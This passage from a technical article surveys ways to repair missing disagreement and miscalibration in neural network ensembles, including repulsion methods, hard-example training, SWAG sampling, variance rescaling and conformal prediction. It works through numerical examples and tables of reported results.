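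The second term estimates the gradient of the members' log density. If the estimate is exact, the two terms balance when the members' density matches the posterior. D'Angelo and Fortuin use this to prove that the members' density converges to the posterior, but only as the number of members goes to infinity.

A small ensemble can be far from this limit. Suppose the posterior of a single weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Without repulsion, two members both end at 0. With repulsion and h = 1, they settle at about −0.52 and 0.52, which gives a variance of 0.27. Two independent draws from the posterior would have an average variance of 0.5. With h = 2 or more, the repulsion is too weak to keep the members apart, and both end at 0 again. D'Angelo and Fortuin adjusted h to the typical distance between members and found that this worked better than a fixed value.

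Increasing the distance between networks' weights can also fail to make their predictions differ. Two networks that compute the same function may have their hidden units in a different order. Their weights may then be far apart, so that k is almost zero and the networks hardly repel each other. The graph networks that Vieira and colleagues studied already had different weights but similar predictions, so pushing their weights further apart might not have helped. In D'Angelo and Fortuin's one-dimensional regression test, which had two clusters of data, neither ordinary ensembles nor ensembles with weight repulsion showed the uncertainty between the clusters.

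### Pushing predictions apart

The same method can compare predictions instead of weights. D'Angelo and Fortuin evaluate every member on a batch of inputs, apply k to the lists of predictions, and calculate how each prediction should move. They then multiply these movements by the gradients of the predictions with respect to the weights to get the weight changes. On the one-dimensional test, the result was very close to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's, including in the gap between the clusters.

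The results on images were mixed. The table shows ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The disagreement ratio is the average disagreement on house numbers divided by the average disagreement on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show how well disagreement and total uncertainty separate the two sets of images.

| | Accuracy | Disagreement ratio | AUROC, disagreement | AUROC, total uncertainty |
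|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 85.6% | 1.67 | 0.736 | 0.843 |
| Weight repulsion | 85.9% | 1.66 | 0.735 | 0.838 |
| Prediction repulsion | 84.9% | 1.75 | 0.758 | 0.791 |

Pushing predictions apart made disagreement more informative, but it lowered accuracy and made total uncertainty worse at identifying unfamiliar images. Abe and colleagues found similar harm when they forced large classifiers to disagree. On the easier task of classifying clothing, pushing predictions apart raised the AUROC of total uncertainty from 0.958 to 0.971 with no loss of accuracy.

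The choice of inputs may explain the loss. Nobody can compare two functions at every input, so D'Angelo and Fortuin compare them at training inputs, where the members should agree. If two regression networks both predict the target of 5, separating their predictions means moving at least one away from 5. Comparing the functions at inputs outside the training data avoids this conflict, but the user then has to decide in advance where the members should disagree.

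### Pushing input gradients apart

*Input-Gradient Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023) avoids the conflict by comparing how members' predictions change with the input. Suppose two members both fit the training point (0, 0) exactly, but one has a slope of 1 there and the other a slope of −1. If both continue as straight lines, they predict 2 and −2 at x = 2, so their variance there is 4. Members with different gradients must be different functions, and two functions with the same gradient everywhere can differ only by a constant.

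Trinh and colleagues use the same kind of update as D'Angelo and Fortuin, but apply the kernel k to the gradients of the predictions with respect to the inputs, averaged over the training examples. For classifiers, they compare only the directions of these gradients, because their lengths shrink as the networks become confident.

On a one-dimensional regression problem with 16 networks, this form of repulsion produced more uncertainty outside the training data than an ordinary ensemble or the other forms did. The comparison is presented as plots that show the larger spread, with no measure of how well it matches the errors.

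The main experiments used ensembles of ten classifiers on CIFAR-100. One version repels the gradients equally in all directions, and another repels them more strongly along the directions where the training images vary most.

| | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 81.8% | 54.3% |
| Weight repulsion | 81.7% | 54.2% |
| Prediction repulsion | 80.1% | 51.9% |
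| Gradient repulsion, equal | 82.1% | 54.1% |
| Gradient repulsion, weighted | 81.4% | 56.1% |

The weighted version gained 1.8 percentage points on corrupted images and lost 0.4 on ordinary ones. Repulsion alone does not explain the gain, because the equal version was no better than an ordinary ensemble on corrupted images. Trinh and colleagues attribute the robustness to the weighting, which encourages the networks to rely on features that vary a lot between images. A mixture of the two versions reached 82.1% accuracy on ordinary images and 55.3% on corrupted ones.

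Calculating and differentiating the input gradients makes training take about three times as long. One pass through the data took 101 seconds, compared with 31 for an ordinary ensemble.

### Giving each member different examples

A more recent method restores disagreement without any repulsion. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that an ordinary ensemble mainly measures sensitivity to the random start. They train each member for a different assumption about how far future data will depart from the training data. In every batch, member i learns only from the fraction δᵢ of examples on which its loss is highest, where

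δᵢ = δ_G + (1 − δ_G)(i − 1)/(M − 1)

With five members, batches of 128 and the default δ_G = 0.5, the members learn from the hardest 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 examples in each batch, respectively. Concentrating on hard examples can imitate a future in which rare kinds of input become common. Wang and colleagues measure uncertainty from the range of probabilities the members give each class. They report that their method detects unfamiliar inputs better than a deep ensemble, and works better for choosing when to withhold a prediction on medical images.

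The method could make even an ensemble of straight-line regressions disagree, because its members no longer minimise the same loss, but Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers. In regression, the examples with the highest loss may be the noisiest, so the disagreement might partly measure noise.

### Sampling around each member

MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov introduced in 2020, trains several networks separately, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each one, and pools samples from all of them. Its spread has two parts:

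spread = variance between the networks' averages + average variance within each network's samples

If two networks have average predictions of 1 and 3, and the samples around each average have a variance of 0.5, the variance between the averages is 1 and the total variance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If both networks converge to the same function, only the 0.5 remains. Sampling around each network can therefore produce disagreement when separate training does not, but the amount depends on the learning rate, as it does in SWAG.

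*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested such combinations on data with realistic distribution shifts, including the regression task of predicting poverty from satellite images. Ensembling single-solution methods generally improved accuracy and calibration by a significant margin. Ensembles were less successful for fine-tuned large language models, where SWAG had the best calibration. In fine-tuning, all members start from the same pre-trained network, which may leave them less room to differ.

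That comparison shows the benefit of adding networks to a single-solution method. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse, whether sampling improves an ensemble that already has many networks. They trained 30 networks per task and formed ensembles of up to 20. Around each network, they fitted either SWAG or one of two versions of the Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of the loss to derive a distribution over the last layer's weights. The table gives the NLL for the SWAG combinations on CIFAR-100 and on QM9, a regression task in which networks output a mean and a variance for the energy of small molecules. "Centre only" uses the average weights at the centre of each SWAG Gaussian, without sampling.

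| Task and method | 1 network | 5 networks | 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, plain ensemble | 1.022 | 0.799 | 0.755 |
| CIFAR-100, centre only | 1.002 | 0.796 | 0.754 |
| CIFAR-100, SWAG | 0.960 | 0.802 | 0.772 |
| QM9, plain ensemble | −3.091 | −3.331 | −3.356 |
| QM9, centre only | −3.160 | −3.400 | −3.424 |
| QM9, SWAG | −3.152 | −3.360 | −3.382 |

On CIFAR-100, sampling helped a single network considerably but made a large ensemble worse. Jordahn and colleagues found the same pattern on most of their tasks. On QM9, SWAG beat the plain ensemble at every size, but the centres alone, without sampling, did better still, so the gain came from averaging the weights and the sampling reduced it.

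Combinations detected unfamiliar data better, though only very slightly in large ensembles, and their NLL on familiar data was worse. On QM9, where the unfamiliar data were molecules from another collection, the centres alone again beat SWAG.

Extra spread may hurt because it can make an ensemble of calibrated members underconfident. Suppose each member's average squared error equals its predicted variance v. By the ambiguity identity, an ensemble with spread S has an average squared error of v − S, but its total predicted variance is v + S. With v = 1 and S = 0.3, it predicts a variance of 1.3 when its average squared error is 0.7. Jordahn and colleagues had tuned the samples around each network to give that network good uncertainty on its own, so combining the networks probably made them underconfident. Shrinking the Gaussians improved the NLL in nearly every case they tried.

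Plain ensembles can have the same problem. On QM9, the mean absolute error fell from 8.9 for one network to 5.5 for twenty, but the calibration error rose from 0.051 to 0.134. If the members' variance outputs already account for their errors, the ensemble may need less total variance as it grows, even if the spread among its members identifies unfamiliar inputs well.

Sampling also takes a lot of memory and tuning. Jordahn and colleagues stored 100 weight deviations for most SWAG models, so one model took about as much memory as 100 plain networks. They also tried at least 21 learning rates for each network. They recommend combining sampling with an ensemble when resources allow only a few networks, preferably sampling only the last layer, and using plain ensembles otherwise. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used a less demanding method in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep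 Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*. They trained two networks together to separate real astronomical events from image artefacts, and built a hybrid uncertainty estimate from the pair. Its calibration was competitive with that of ensembles that need far more computing resources.

### Rescaling the variance

Corrections after training leave the members and their predictions unchanged. The simplest multiplies every predicted variance by one constant c, fitted on data that the networks did not train on. Setting the derivative of the average NLL with respect to c to zero gives

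c = average of (y − μ)²/σ²

If errors are typically three times the predicted standard deviation, c is 9 and all the intervals become three times as wide. If an ensemble has become underconfident as it grew, c is below 1 and the intervals become narrower. A spread of exactly zero remains zero for any value of c.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of the intervals directly, without assuming that errors are Gaussian. Its simplest form uses one of the largest absolute errors on held-out data as the half-width of every interval. With 99 held-out errors, a 90% interval uses the 90th smallest. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the held-out data, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. This guarantee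 holds for any network, including one with a degenerate uncertainty estimate.

However, the guarantee concerns the average over all inputs. Suppose an ensemble has the same spread everywhere, and its errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 on 90% of inputs and 5 on the other 10%. A half-width of 2.1 gives the desired coverage:

0.9 × 96.4% + 0.1 × 32.6% = 90.0%

The intervals cover about 96% of the true values in the large group but only about 33% in the small one, where errors are largest. A user who sees only the overall coverage would think the uncertainty estimate works. If the small group grows to half of the inputs in use, overall coverage falls to 64%.

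Rescaling the variance has the same limitation. The constant variance with the best NLL is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, which gives a Gaussian 90% interval with a half-width of 3.03. This interval covers 99.8% of the large group and 46% of the small one.

Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation before sorting the errors makes the intervals adapt to the input. Suppose the spread ranks the groups correctly but is too small, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. In both groups, 90% of the errors are below 16.4 times the predicted standard deviation, so the half-widths become 1.64 and 8.2, and coverage is 90% in each group. If the spread is constant, the division doesn't change the intervals. Conformal prediction therefore preserves the spread's information about where errors are large but cannot add to it.

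If the user can identify the groups, calibrating each one separately also gives 90% coverage in both. This requires enough held-out data from every group, so it is impossible for a region with no data. There, the uncertainty has to come from an assumption, such as the prior used in random functions and anchoring.

### Checking whether a repair worked

To check whether the members disagree, one can calculate the pairwise differences between their predictions, both on the training data and on inputs chosen to lie outside it. A fix for missing disagreement should increase the differences on the outside inputs without making the mean prediction worse on inputs similar to the training data.

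More disagreement is not necessarily better, so the spread also has to be compared with the errors in each region of the input space. One can hold back a whole region during training, as in the turbulence study, and then divide the average squared error in each region by the average predicted variance there. In the two-group example with a constant variance of 3.4, this ratio is exactly 1 overall, but 0.29 in the large group and 7.4 in the small one. Seligmann and colleagues propose a signed calibration error, which averages the actual minus the stated coverage over several interval levels. It is negative when a model is mostly overconfident and positive when it is mostly underconfident, so calculating it for each region shows whether the intervals there need to be wider or narrower.

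Comparing an ensemble's NLL with that of a constant-variance baseline tests whether the ensemble's variance contains any information about where errors occur. The baseline uses the ensemble's mean and a single variance fitted on held-out data. In the two-group example, the baseline has an NLL of 2.03, and the correct variances would give 1.58. A variance estimate that does no better than 2.03, even after rescaling, is no more useful for these predictions than a constant.

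Together, the results indicate which repair to try:

| Result | Likely fault | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree outside the data, where errors are large | Training removed their differences | Random functions, anchoring, or repulsion of predictions or gradients |
| Weights differ but predictions do not | Different copies of similar functions | The same, but not weight repulsion |
| Only a few networks are affordable, and they agree | Too little variety | Sampling around each network |
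| Errors and spread rise together, but the ratio is wrong everywhere | Wrong size | Rescaling or conformal prediction with scaled errors |
| Spread is low and errors are large in a region with data | An error that all members share | A better model, or separate calibration for that region |
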